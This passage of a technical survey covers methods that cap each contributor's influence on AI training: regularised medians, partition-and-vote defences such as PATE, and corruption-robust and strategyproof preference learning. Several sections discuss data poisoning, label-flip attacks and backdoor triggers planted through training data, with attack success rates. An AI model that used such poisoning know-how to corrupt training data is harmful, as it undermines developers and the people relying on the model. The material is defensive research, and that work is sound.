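| Scores submitted | Mean | Median | Regularised median, L = 0.1 |
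|---|---|---|---|
| One 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Five 1s | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Twenty 1s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty 1s and five −10s | −1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty 1s and twelve −10s | −3.1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The proof of the cap is similar to the one for regularised reward models. Removing a voter changes the slope of the expression by at most 1 at any point. The spring makes the slope rise by at least 1/L for each unit of z, so the minimum can move by at most L. A misreport replaces one score with another, so it can move the result by up to 2L. If L = 0.1, for example, a lone voter can choose any result from −0.1 to 0.1.

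The rule is also strategyproof for someone with single-peaked preferences about one item's score. It equals the ordinary median of the n real scores and n + 1 imaginary ones, spaced 2L apart from −nL to nL. With one voter and L = 0.1, the imaginary scores are −0.1 and 0.1, so a real score of 10 gives a median of 0.1. By Moulin's theorem, nobody with such preferences gains by lying under a median of this kind. But this argument fails for people who care about rankings, because someone who wants one video to beat another may gain by giving the rival an unfairly low score.

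The price of the cap is that the rule understates honest agreement when few people vote. Five people who sincerely give a 1 get only 0.5. Lowering L to 0.01 would tighten the cap tenfold, but it would then take 100 voters to reach 1. The designer also has to decide what a score of 0 means, since items with few votes stay close to it. And L applies to each item separately, so someone who scores 1,000 items could shift all of them by 0.1. (A later section covers groups that coordinate their votes or open many accounts.)

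For designers who want an average, Allouah and colleagues offer a variant that clips each score to a range around a regularised median and averages the clipped scores. The range widens in proportion to the number of voters, while each voter's weight in the average shrinks at the same rate, so nobody's influence grows. If every score lies between −1 and 1, the variant with L = 0.1 equals the ordinary mean once eighty people have voted.

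People may also use the same scale differently. A harsh reviewer's 3 may mean the same as a generous reviewer's 5, and with sparse scores an item's result can depend on which of them rated it. Allouah and colleagues' full method, Mehestan, compares pairs of voters on items both have scored and uses the capped average to put their scores on a common scale. It then combines the adjusted scores with the regularised median. Each step uses a cap of L/7, which keeps any voter's total effect on an item within L.

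Mehestan provably recovers the shared preferences of voters who agree but use different scales, provided the scores meet certain conditions. Every pair of voters must have scored at least two of the same items, and each voter must have given those two items different scores. Every item must also have enough scores, and the number required can be very large. For four items with true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the guarantee at L = 0.1 needs more than 1,280 scores per item.

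Mehestan did well in simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, where Allouah and colleagues measured how closely the results matched the true scores. Without malicious voters, setting L to 0.1 made the results only slightly worse than having no cap. When malicious voters gave random scores to every item and honest voters scored only about 8% of them, the capped version did clearly better. But when scores were extremely sparse, many voters had too few items in common for Mehestan to compare their scales. In that case, stretching each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 and taking the median worked better.

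## Dividing contributors into groups and taking a noisy vote

Robust aggregation combines updates or scores that arrive separately, so it doesn't help a developer who trains one model on everybody's data at once. Training many separate models caps each person's influence without calculating how far one person's data can move a large network. Suppose 10,000 people contribute. The developer puts each person in exactly one of 250 groups of 40, trains a model on each group's data and has the 250 models vote on every answer. One person's data could completely change their own group's model, but it doesn't affect the other 249, so it changes at most one vote on each answer.

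*Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) describes a general method of this kind, subsample-and-aggregate, which the same researchers first presented in 2007. The method runs a calculation on many small random samples of the data, combines the results using the median or another rule that a few odd results can't move far, and adds noise. The calculation can be any computer program, because the privacy proof relies only on the combining step. The samples can overlap, which simplifies the analysis but lets one person's data affect up to about √m of the m results, instead of only one as with separate groups.

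### How many people an answer withstands

Suppose the 250 models vote on whether the assistant should answer a particular doubtful request, and the result is 150 yes to 100 no. Each person who flips a vote narrows the margin by two. No 24 people can change the answer, because they can only narrow the vote to 126 to 124, but 25 can force a tie. In general, k people cannot change an answer that leads by at least 2k + 1 votes.

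Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate. The developer doesn't need to know who misreported, or whether anyone did. If no more than 24 people misreported, their honest reports would have produced the same answer.

A certificate covers one answer, not the whole model. Suppose the vote is 126 to 124 on 50 of 1,000 prompts. An average group's model votes with the majority on about 25 of these, so one person who controls that model could force ties on those prompts. The same person would have no effect on the prompt with 150 votes to 100. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which proved this kind of certificate for neural networks, therefore lets the attacker choose different training data to corrupt for each test case.

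The certificate also applies to backdoors, in which a hidden phrase in the prompt triggers bad behaviour, as long as the attacker can plant them only through the training data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023)). The developer can count the votes on a prompt that contains the phrase without knowing that the phrase is a trigger.

### Adding noise to the vote

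Without noise, one person has no effect on a clear vote but can decide a very close one. *Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, or PATE, deals with close votes by adding noise. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, add separate Laplace noise to each answer's count and release only the answer with the highest noisy count. One flipped vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so a noise scale of 20 gives ε = 0.1 per answer. (Their account of the experiments gives 0.05, but their own theorem gives 0.1.)

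| Votes | People the answer survives without noise | Chance that noise reverses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 250 to 0 | 124 | under 0.01% |
| 200 to 50 | 74 | 0.1% |
| 150 to 100 | 24 | 9% |
| 130 to 120 | 4 | 38% |
| 126 to 124 | 0 | 48% |

With this noise, one person can change the chance of either answer by at most about 2.5 percentage points, even when the vote is nearly tied. But in the 150 to 100 vote, the side with 100 votes now wins about one time in eleven.

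### Training a student on a few answers

Each noisy answer adds to the total ε, so the developer can't let the group models answer users indefinitely. Papernot and colleagues instead have these models, the teachers, vote on a fixed number of public, unlabelled examples. The developer then trains a new model, the student, on the noisy results. Only the student answers users, and its answers don't add to ε because it isn't trained directly on the contributors' data.

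The limit on how much a contributor could gain by lying then rises with the number of released answers. At ε = 0.1 per answer, it is 0.05 for one answer and about 0.12 for ten, 0.38 for 100 and 0.89 for 1,000, if the developer adds up the privacy losses as tightly as possible. These limits cover everything a person submitted, because all of it goes to one teacher.

Papernot and colleagues trained 250 teachers on handwritten digits and another 250 on photographs of house numbers. For the digits, 100 noisy answers and a larger set of unlabelled images were enough to train a student with 98.0% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary model. For the house numbers, the student reached 90.7% with 1,000 answers but only 82.7% with 500, compared with 92.8% for an ordinary model. These results are from 2016 and cover simple tasks, where the teachers usually agreed by a wide margin.

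They reported ε = 2.04 for the digits, using a calculation that gives a smaller ε when the teachers agree. That figure depends on the actual votes, but a limit on the gain from lying has to hold whatever the others report. A calculation that doesn't use the votes gives ε = 5.80 for the same 100 answers.

*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes later versions of PATE that use less of the privacy budget by releasing an answer only when the vote is decisive. This is sensible for images of digits, where a split vote usually means a bad image. When the votes express preferences, this rule leaves the student model with no guidance on the prompts that people disagree about.

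A student trained without noise can have a certificate for the whole model. If no k people can change any answer in its training set, they can't change the student. But the closest vote then determines k. Dropping the close votes doesn't fully solve this, because one person may be able to change whether a vote is dropped.

### Choosing the groups

More groups mean more votes, which can make a certificate larger or allow more noise, but they also leave each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In the table, the certificate is the number of training images that can be added or removed with half the test images still certain to keep their correct answers.

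| Training images | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |

For the photographs, going from 50 groups to 250 made both the accuracy and the certificate worse, because the models became too weak for enough of them to predict the right answer. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting across groups is still within a constant factor of the best possible defence if each group uses the most data-efficient learning method. This argument depends on a conjecture that the paper doesn't prove in general.

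Voting also corrects fewer errors than it would if the models' errors were independent. In that case, if 250 models each chose correctly between two answers 60% of the time, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. In the PATE experiments, teachers with an average accuracy of 84% on digits produced a noisy vote that was right only 93% of the time. Noise explains part of the shortfall, but models of the same design also tend to fail on the same images. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that committees of language models pick up common biases when their training data overlap.

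The developer should put all of a person's examples in the same group. If a rater's 500 comparisons were assigned at random, they would reach about 216 of the 250 groups, and the rater could in the worst case change 216 votes. Levine and Feizi assigned each image by its contents, so an altered image could move to a different group and affect two votes. Assigning people by verified identity keeps all of a person's reports in one group, even if the person changes them. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) describes PATE with each user's data in a single group. If the cap applies to each data vendor, all of a vendor's raters belong in the same group.

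No group's model should use anything computed from all the contributors' data. Levine and Feizi borrowed an image classifier that adjusted its inputs using averages over the full training set. This would have let one image affect every group's model, so they recalculated the averages separately for each group. They also sorted the examples and fixed the random seeds, because a certificate is valid only if unchanged data always produces the same model.

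Groups can safely share information from a trusted source, and doing so can help a great deal. When Levine and Feizi assumed that attackers could change only the labels, they let every group learn from all the unlabelled photographs. With 250 groups, the vote's accuracy rose from 56% to 90%, and the certificate reached 124 changed labels. Preference data can work similarly if the developer writes the prompts and generates the responses. Raters then control only the verdicts, so every group can start from the same language model and the same text.

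*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, in a fixed pattern that still yields certificates. This can make the certificates larger, but one person then affects more than one vote, so a noisy vote would need more noise.

### Language models that vote on each word

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects what comes next. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have the models vote on every token. The weakest certificate among the tokens applies to the whole reply.

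They split a public set of preference data into 20 groups and trained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on each. With ordinary majority voting, 86% to 95% of first tokens were guaranteed to stay the same if one example changed. Only 10% to 46% were guaranteed to stay the same if nine changed, because that guarantee requires all 20 models to agree. On average, the guarantees against one changed example covered about the first six tokens of a reply, and those against nine covered no more than half a token. These guarantees apply to changes in examples, and would apply to people only if the developer had divided the data into groups by person.

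Producing a particular harmful answer takes more people than just changing the answer. Suppose somebody wants a third answer that no group gave in the vote of 150 to 100. Twenty-five people can force a tie between the first two answers, but the third wins outright only if 84 people switch votes to it, leaving 83 for each of the others. Ghitu and Wicker calculate certificates of this kind. On the preference data, their certificates against a chosen unsafe reply covered 20 to 25 tokens with one changed example and 8 or 9 with nine.

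In another experiment, they trained 500 models on 100 examples each to choose which software tool an AI agent should use. For half the test prompts, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the agent call a different tool. An answer certified as hard to change can still be wrong, and the vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time. Running the 500 models one after another on one graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds.

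The vote can also help when no certificate applies. Ghitu and Wicker corrupted 10% of the preference data to make models bring up a chosen subject. That much corrupted data is enough to reach all 20 groups. In the worst case they tested, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against a single model and 6% of the time against the vote.

### Releasing text privately

Other researchers use groups for private prediction, which protects a model's outputs instead of its weights. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) gives a language model one private document at a time, clips the score the model assigns to each possible next token, and adds up the scores across documents. It then applies the exponential mechanism to the totals to draw a token, so the random sampling that chatbots normally use replaces added noise.

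In the simplest version, clipping every score to between −0.025 and 0.025 gives ε = 0.1 per token if one document changes. With two possible tokens and 250 documents split 150 to 100, the favourite would be chosen 92% of the time, about as often as with the noisy vote. If there were 50,000 possible tokens and all but these two had the lowest score, the favourite would be chosen only 3.5% of the time. A large vocabulary therefore requires more agreement, a weaker guarantee or a shortlist of tokens.

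Long conversations are harder still. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) tested PMixED, which blends the predictions of several privately trained models with those of a public one. At a fixed privacy level, PMixED kept at most 56% of the improvement that the private text could give a small GPT-2 model. After a million tokens it kept 1% to 3%, because each token's share of the privacy budget was so small that the output was nearly the public model's.

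Their own method kept 98%, but it doesn't cap each contributor's influence. It uses 128 overlapping groups and puts each record in 64 of them, so one contributor could affect half the votes. The method limits what an observer can infer when the system picks one of the 128 models at random, but not what a contributor can achieve with the most effective false data.

A developer can avoid the growing privacy loss by releasing a fixed amount of text once and reusing it. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) uses private prediction to produce synthetic text in bulk. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) describes PromptPATE, in which teachers label public examples and the labeled examples go into a language model's prompt, so there is no student model to train.

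### Votes among reward models

This method suits preference data well because each comparison has only two possible answers. A developer could train one reward model per group, have these models vote on new pairs of responses, and train a final reward model on the noisy results.

Some systems for training on scattered preference data already have part of this structure. In *APPA* (2026), each country or demographic group scores responses with its own preference model, and a server combines the scores to train the assistant. Because groups submit numeric scores instead of single votes, a group's influence depends on how the server combines them. FedBiscuit, from *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024), trains a separate preference model for each cluster of clients. But it first trains all the models on a changing mix of clients and only then clusters the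 clients by preference, so one person's data can affect several models. As a result, the number of clusters can't be used to work out how many false reports an answer would survive.

### What large models can afford

Training all the group models doesn't have to take much more computation than training one model, since each uses only a fraction of the data. But running 250 full models takes 250 times as much computation per token as running one. With reward models, the groups can avoid most of this extra computation by sharing a frozen language model and training only their own final layers. The language model then runs once per response, and the small final layers run 250 times.

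For reward models, the number of contributors is a tighter constraint than computation. To release 1,000 verdicts instead of 100 with the same 0.38 limit on the gain from lying, the developer has to raise the noise scale from 20 to about 63. Noise would then reverse a vote of 150 to 100 almost a third of the time. With 2,500 groups split in the same proportion, noise would reverse the result only 0.1% of the time, but at 40 people per group the developer would need 100,000 contributors. Most minority views are also outvoted within random groups of this size, before the final count, which a later section covers.

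For pretraining, however, each group would need enough text to train a capable language model from scratch. Splitting VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens into 250 groups would leave each model with 52 billion. The developer would also have to train a full set of weights for every group.

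## Learning from preference data: resisting corruption and rewarding honesty

Splitting raters into groups caps each person's influence on any kind of model. Other methods work only on preference data. They change how the developer learns from raters' choices, so that false choices do less damage or benefit the rater less.

### Why reward models reward tactical ratings

Training makes reward models rank responses by their Borda score, or average win rate. Suppose raters compare every pair of responses equally often. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over all its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average, so ranking by reward is the same as ranking by average win rate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that this happens even when designers intend to stay neutral about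 how to combine preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with drawing attention to the effect, which can give raters a reason to misreport.

Suppose 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 45 rank them B, C, A, and each answer's score is its average win rate against the other two. A wins 55% of its comparisons against each rival, so it scores 55%. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, so it scores 72.5% and ranks first, although a majority likes A best. If 36 of the 55 falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's score drops to 54.5% and their favourite, A, ranks first.

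### Limiting the error or limiting the gain

A developer worried about false verdicts can aim for two guarantees. Corruption-robust learning assumes that at most a fraction α of the data is arbitrary, and limits the resulting error. Incentive-compatible learning assumes that anyone may lie to get a model they like better, and limits how much each person gains by lying.

The mean of caution levels between 0 and 1 is corruption-robust. If 5% of the reports are arbitrary, the result is off by at most 0.05. But each person can still gain by exaggerating, because this moves the mean closer to the level they want. When all 100 people in the running example exaggerate, every report is false, so α is 1 and the guarantee allows any result on the scale.

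By contrast, in a majority vote between two finished assistants, nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less, but a few corrupted votes can change a close result. If 5,050 of 10,000 raters prefer the first assistant and 4,950 prefer the second, switching 51 votes from the first to the second reverses the outcome. If the majority values the first at 1 and the second at 0, and the minority is nearly indifferent, corrupting half a per cent of the votes lowers average utility by about 0.5.

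### Corruption before and after privacy

Adding privacy can make corruption more damaging. Randomised response protects raters by flipping some verdicts at random before the developer sees them. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study the case where an attacker can also inspect the data and change a share α of the verdicts. They find that it matters whether the attacker acts before or after the random flipping.

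Suppose a million raters compare the same two responses and 60% prefer the first. At ε = 0.1, randomised response keeps each verdict with probability 52.5% and flips it otherwise, so only about 50.5% of the recorded verdicts favour the first response. The developer knows the flipping rate and can recover the 60% by multiplying the distance from 50% by c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 20.

If an attacker reverses 1% of the verdicts before the random flipping, the corrected estimate falls to 59%. If the attacker instead reverses 1% after the flipping, the recorded share falls to 49.5%. The correction magnifies that change too, so the estimate falls to 40%, which turns a clear majority into a minority.

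| ε per verdict | Chance that a verdict is kept | Shift from reversing 1% before flipping | Shift from reversing 1% after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1 point | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1 point | 4.1 points |
| 1 | 73% | 1 point | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 88% | 1 point | 1.3 points |

Zhou and colleagues prove limits with the same pattern for RLHF with a linear reward model. If the comparisons cover all the features well, the error has one part proportional to α and another that shrinks as 1/√n with n comparisons, so collecting more data reduces only the second part. Privacy multiplies the second part by c whether the corruption comes before or after the flipping, but it multiplies the first part by c only if the corruption comes after. They prove similar limits for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

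The order matters in practice when the flipping happens on raters' own devices. The device still randomises the verdicts of raters who lie about their preference, but raters who tamper with the software can send any verdict. At ε = 0.1, tampering gives a rater about 20 times as much influence as lying.

A developer whom raters trust can avoid the problem by collecting the true verdicts and adding randomness during training instead. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, find that the total error is then the sum of the error from privacy and the error from corruption. They also extend the analysis to non-linear models, assuming a slightly weaker attacker. In that setting, corruption after flipping multiplies the corruption part of the error by √c, or about 4.5 at ε = 0.1.

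The method replaces the usual training loss, which grows without limit as the model's probability for a reported verdict approaches zero, with the squared error of the predicted probability. This error never exceeds 1, so one false verdict can add only a limited amount to the total loss. However, the version that adds randomness during training uses the exponential mechanism to choose among whole models, which is too slow to be practical for large models.

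Both papers prove only upper limits on the error, so they don't rule out a method for which the order matters less. The limits can also be too loose to use, because they grow exponentially with the range of the scores. For example, in a linear reward model with ten features and a true weight vector of length at most 5, 1% corruption gives a limit of at least 15 on the distance between the estimated and true weights, ignoring constants, even though no two permitted weight vectors are more than 10 apart.

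The parameter α is a share of comparisons, not of people. If ten of 1,000 raters supply half the comparisons, as in an earlier example, 1% of the raters can corrupt half the data, and no useful guarantee remains. So corruption-robust training doesn't replace a cap on each rater's contributions.

### Removing the comparisons that could do the most damage

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, decide which comparisons are most dangerous before training starts. They study DPO in a simplified model, where the probability of each response depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. In this model, reversing a verdict always changes the comparison's gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features, whatever the current weights are. (Here β sets how strongly DPO keeps the assistant close to its starting point.)

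The developer can therefore calculate the size of this change, called the comparison's impact, without knowing which verdicts are false. Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the highest impact, and a softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. A comparison's impact is the same whichever response the rater chose, so the rule doesn't penalise raters for unusual opinions.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons have an impact of 1 and the rest have an impact of 0.2. Under ordinary training, an attacker who reverses 100 verdicts can shift the average gradient by up to 0.1. If the developer first deletes the 100 comparisons with an impact of 1, the attacker can shift it by only about 0.022.

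But deleting comparisons also shifts the gradient, even when nobody cheats. The paper's general limit on that shift is 0.12 in this example, which brings the total to 0.142. That is more than the attacker could achieve against ordinary training. The same is true in general, because the formula adds the limit on the shift from deletion to a quantity at least as large as the limit for ordinary training. The guarantee improves on ordinary training only if the deleted comparisons would have affected the model in much the same way as the others.

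Yang and colleagues tested their methods on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, after reversing 30% of the verdicts. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far each trained policy was from the one that clean data would have produced, using a statistical distance that is 0 for identical policies. When the attacker reversed the highest-impact comparisons, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer method and 0.018 for Trim-K. This attack is the best case for Trim-K, which deletes exactly the comparisons that the attacker reversed.

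An attack aimed at a chosen target policy was harder to resist. Combining trimming with a penalty for moving far from the starting weights gave a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. In tests on three datasets, the combination did better than ordinary DPO when the attacker reversed 20% to 30% of the verdicts. With fewer reversals, the information lost through trimming could outweigh the protection. The developer has to guess K, and the guarantee fails if the attacker reverses more than K verdicts.

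The word "robust" in a method's name can refer to a different problem. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) guards against errors in the estimated share of people who prefer a response. If the estimate is 80% and the model already favours that response, the method might train as if the share were only 60%. But it needs several verdicts or a probability for each pair of responses. With only one yes-or-no verdict per pair, it is identical to ordinary DPO unless the developer adds some artificial doubt to each verdict.

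### How one rater misleads existing methods

None of these methods gives raters a reason to be honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues show how easily a self-interested rater can gain by misreporting under two existing methods for learning from people who disagree. They assume that each rater values a response by a weighted sum of its features, and that the methods have enough data to learn the weights each rater reports.

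Suppose one rater cares only about an answer's brevity and another only about its warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. A method that maximises total utility chooses A, which gives each rater 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the two reported weights on warmth cancel out and the method chooses B. The first rater's utility then rises to 0.75 and the second's falls to 0.

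MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to do its best for the worst-off rater, has a similar weakness. Suppose the second rater puts a weight of 0.5 on each feature. With honest reports, the method chooses A, because B would leave the second rater with only 0.375. If the first rater again pretends to dislike warmth, A appears to give them nothing. They then look like the worst-off rater, so the method switches to B, which they actually prefer.

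In the paper's worst case, one rater ruins the result for everybody else. Take 101 raters, 100 of whom each value A at about 0.01, so A is worth about 1 to the group. The last rater values B at 0.001, and nobody else values it. This rater claims to put a weight of 1 on a third feature, which only B has. That claim just outweighs the other 100 raters, so B is chosen and the group's total utility falls from about 1 to 0.001.

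The lie works because the method lets one rater claim to care 100 times as much as each of the others. If the developer first scaled everyone's weights to the same length, A would win easily. Scaling would limit this kind of exaggeration, but it would also erase real differences in how much people care.

### Whether chance gets round the 1/k limit

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best attainable average utility. Suppose 100 raters each have a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all of them value one compromise answer at 0.99. A dictatorship or a random ballot would choose one person's favourite, for an average utility of 0.01, while the compromise would give 0.99.

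For methods that use chance, the proof relies on a later theorem by Gibbard. As the paper states it, every strategyproof method of this kind is a lottery over dictatorships and rules that always choose between the same two answers. This description omits some strategyproof methods, such as one where the developer draws a rater at random and then tosses a coin between that rater's two favourite answers. Nobody can gain by lying, because an honest report gives the drawn rater the two answers they value most. In the example, this method chooses the compromise half the time and gives an average utility of 0.5.

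So the proof, as written, doesn't cover every randomised method. The 1/k limit still applies to the coin toss, but showing this takes a different example. If each rater has two private favourites and the compromise is everyone's third choice, the coin toss never chooses the compromise. Spreading the choice over more of the drawn rater's favourites fails the same way once each rater has enough private favourites. Randomising can therefore help when there are only a few possible answers, but a language model has an enormous number.

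### A median over raters' weights

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions about what the model can do. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a rater's verdicts.)

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate, which is wider for raters with less data.
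3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. The margins of error turn this into a range of possible medians.
4. Score each possible policy by its worst value anywhere in that range, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The guarantees hold only if the reward is linear in known features, the developer decides which comparisons each rater sees, and the policy can set the average level of each feature independently, for example anywhere from −1 to 1.

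If the algorithm had every reported weight exactly, the best policy would set a feature to 1 when its median weight is positive and to −1 when the median is negative. Raters would in effect decide by majority vote whether the assistant should have more or less of each feature. Lying about a feature could only push the vote away from what the rater wants, so the algorithm would be strategyproof.

This argument fails if the features are linked, as they are when answers A and B are the only ones available. Three raters have weights on brevity and warmth of (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.9). The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so A wins. If the first rater reports a warmth weight of 0, the median for warmth falls to 0.2 and B wins, which raises that rater's utility from 0.7 to 0.75. Features of real assistants' answers are linked in many ways. For example, an answer can't be both very short and very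 thorough.

Even with independent features, the algorithm is only approximately truthful, because it has to estimate the weights from noisy verdicts. Suppose a rater slightly prefers more caution, with a weight of 0.05, and compares 50 pairs that differ by 1 on that feature. Honest verdicts favour the more cautious answer only 51% of the time. If the algorithm ignored the margins of error, it would have about a 57% chance of getting the direction of the preference right. The rater could raise that chance to almost 100% by answering as if their weight were 1, but they would gain little, since the whole decision is worth only 0.1 to them. With 5,000 comparisons, the algorithm would have a 96% chance of getting an honest rater's direction right, so the rater would gain even less by exaggerating.

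### More data per rater, not more raters

With d features and n comparisons per rater, a rater can gain at most κ√(d/n) from misreporting, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. κ is large if the rater's comparisons provide little information about some policy that the algorithm could choose. The data must cover all these policies because a liar might steer the algorithm towards any of them, whereas ordinary accuracy guarantees need good data only about the best policy. The theorem applies only to lies that follow some invented set of weights, not to every possible pattern of false verdicts.

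Suppose there are ten features, each ranging from −1 to 1, and each rater's comparisons vary evenly across all of them, so that κ is about 3.2. With 50 comparisons per rater, the formula gives 1.4. If raters' weights have a length of at most 1, their best and worst outcomes differ by up to 6.3, so the limit is about 22% of that range. With 5,000 comparisons per rater, the limit falls to about 2%. Including the constants omitted here would make both percentages larger.

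Going from 100 raters to 10,000 would tighten this limit under an average, but under this algorithm it loosens the limit slightly. Capping the number of comparisons per rater doesn't help either, because each rater counts once in the median however many comparisons they make. A low cap only makes it harder to ensure honesty.

The second guarantee limits how far average utility falls short of the best attainable. Leaving out the same factors, the shortfall is at most

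√(d/k) + k · κ* · √(d/n),

where κ* measures how well the least informative rater's comparisons cover the best policy. This holds if raters are honest, and also if they use any strategy that is never worse for them than another, whatever the others do.

Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. With 100 raters, ten features, a κ* of 3.2 and 50 comparisons per rater, the second term is over 140, which is far too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 100 million comparisons per rater. The algorithm might do much better in practice, but the proof doesn't show this.

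The first term also depends on an assumption that the proof doesn't spell out. It treats the median of the raters' weights as an estimate of their mean that improves as more raters join, which is true only if the population's median and mean are equal. Suppose 70% of raters give caution a weight of −0.2 and 30% give it 0.9. The mean is 0.13, so more caution would raise average utility. But the median is −0.2 however many people take part, and the algorithm chooses as little caution as possible. The shortfall stays at 0.26. (A later section covers what honest minorities lose.)

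### Which guarantee suits which project

Corruption-robust learning suits projects in which most contributors have no reason to lie but a few may be hostile, such as collecting many comparisons from paid raters who don't care how the assistant turns out. The developer needs a believable upper limit on the share of bad comparisons, which requires limiting how much each person or vendor can submit. Feedback from anonymous users is harder to handle, because one person with many accounts can push the share of bad comparisons above any assumed limit (a later section covers attacks through user feedback).

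Incentive-compatible learning suits a panel whose members all have a stake in the result, such as patient groups and insurers setting rules for a medical assistant. Every member has a reason to exaggerate, so it would be naive to assume that 95% of them are honest. A panel is also small enough for the developer to check identities and ask each member for many comparisons. The median algorithm is most plausible if the panel decides a few separate settings, such as how cautious and how formal the assistant should be, rather than the whole reward model. A majority vote on each setting also withstands a few corrupted votes, unless the panel is almost evenly split.

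## Coalitions and organised groups

Most of the limits so far apply to one person acting alone, but people can also form a coalition, a group whose members coordinate their reports. For example, a trade association can email its members a list of answers to mark down, and a political campaign or an operator of fake accounts can do much the same. A coalition's power depends on its size and on the rule that combines the reports.

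### What a coalition can do under each rule

A group of k people who each have an ε of 0.01 has a combined ε of 0.01k under the group rule. According to the gain formula, the most they can shift the probability of any outcome is 0.05 for ten people, 0.46 for 100 and nearly 1 for 1,000.

If all the members of a group want the same outcome, each gets the full benefit of the shift they cause together. Someone who lies alone can gain at most 0.005, while each member of a group of ten can gain up to 0.05 for the same effort, so people have a good reason to organise. Still, Pai and Roth count it as a strength of differential privacy that its guarantee weakens gradually as the group grows, because strategyproof rules in general offer no guarantee against collusion.

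The table compares four rules for 10,000 contributors, 7,000 of whom want a caution level of 0.2 and 3,000 of whom want 0.9. The last row is for a separate item that members score.

| Most that a coalition can change | 10 members | 100 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any outcome, with ε = 0.01 per person | 0.05 | 0.46 | nearly 1 |
| Mean caution level | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
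| Median caution level | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz-resilient score, with L = 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The mean moves in proportion to the size of the coalition. The median stays at 0.2 until the coalition can shift the middle report, which here would take about 2,000 people in the majority switching sides or 4,000 new accounts. The median is this hard to move because the split is lopsided. If opinion were almost evenly divided, a few people switching sides could change it substantially.

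As explained earlier, F extra voters can move a Lipschitz-resilient score by at most F × L. But F is the number of accounts, which can be easy to create. Allouah and colleagues mention that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

### Group strategyproofness

A rule is group-strategyproof if no group can make every member better off by misreporting. *Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location* (Sui and Boutilier, 2015) studies this property for decisions such as where to build a library when everyone wants it close to their own home.

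On a line, the median is group-strategyproof. A coalition can raise the median only if some member whose ideal is at or below the median reports a level above it, and the new median is then further from that member's ideal. The same argument applies in reverse to lowering the median.

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for individuals under the conditions given earlier, but it isn't group-strategyproof. Suppose three people set an assistant's caution and formality, and each wants the result as close as possible to their ideal point. Ann wants (1, 0), Bob wants (0, 1) and Carol wants (0, 0). If they report honestly, the result is (0, 0), which is 1 away from both Ann's ideal and Bob's. If Ann and Bob both report (0.5, 0.5), that becomes the result, and each is now 0.71 away. Carol, who had what she wanted, is also 0.71 away. This adapts Sui and Boutilier's counterexample, in which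 everybody joins the coalition and everybody gains.

Coordination of that kind can even improve the outcome under a bad rule. In the earlier budget example, the coordinate-wise median gives every project nothing. If the three people agree to report an equal split, the median gives that split instead, which is closer to each person's ideal.

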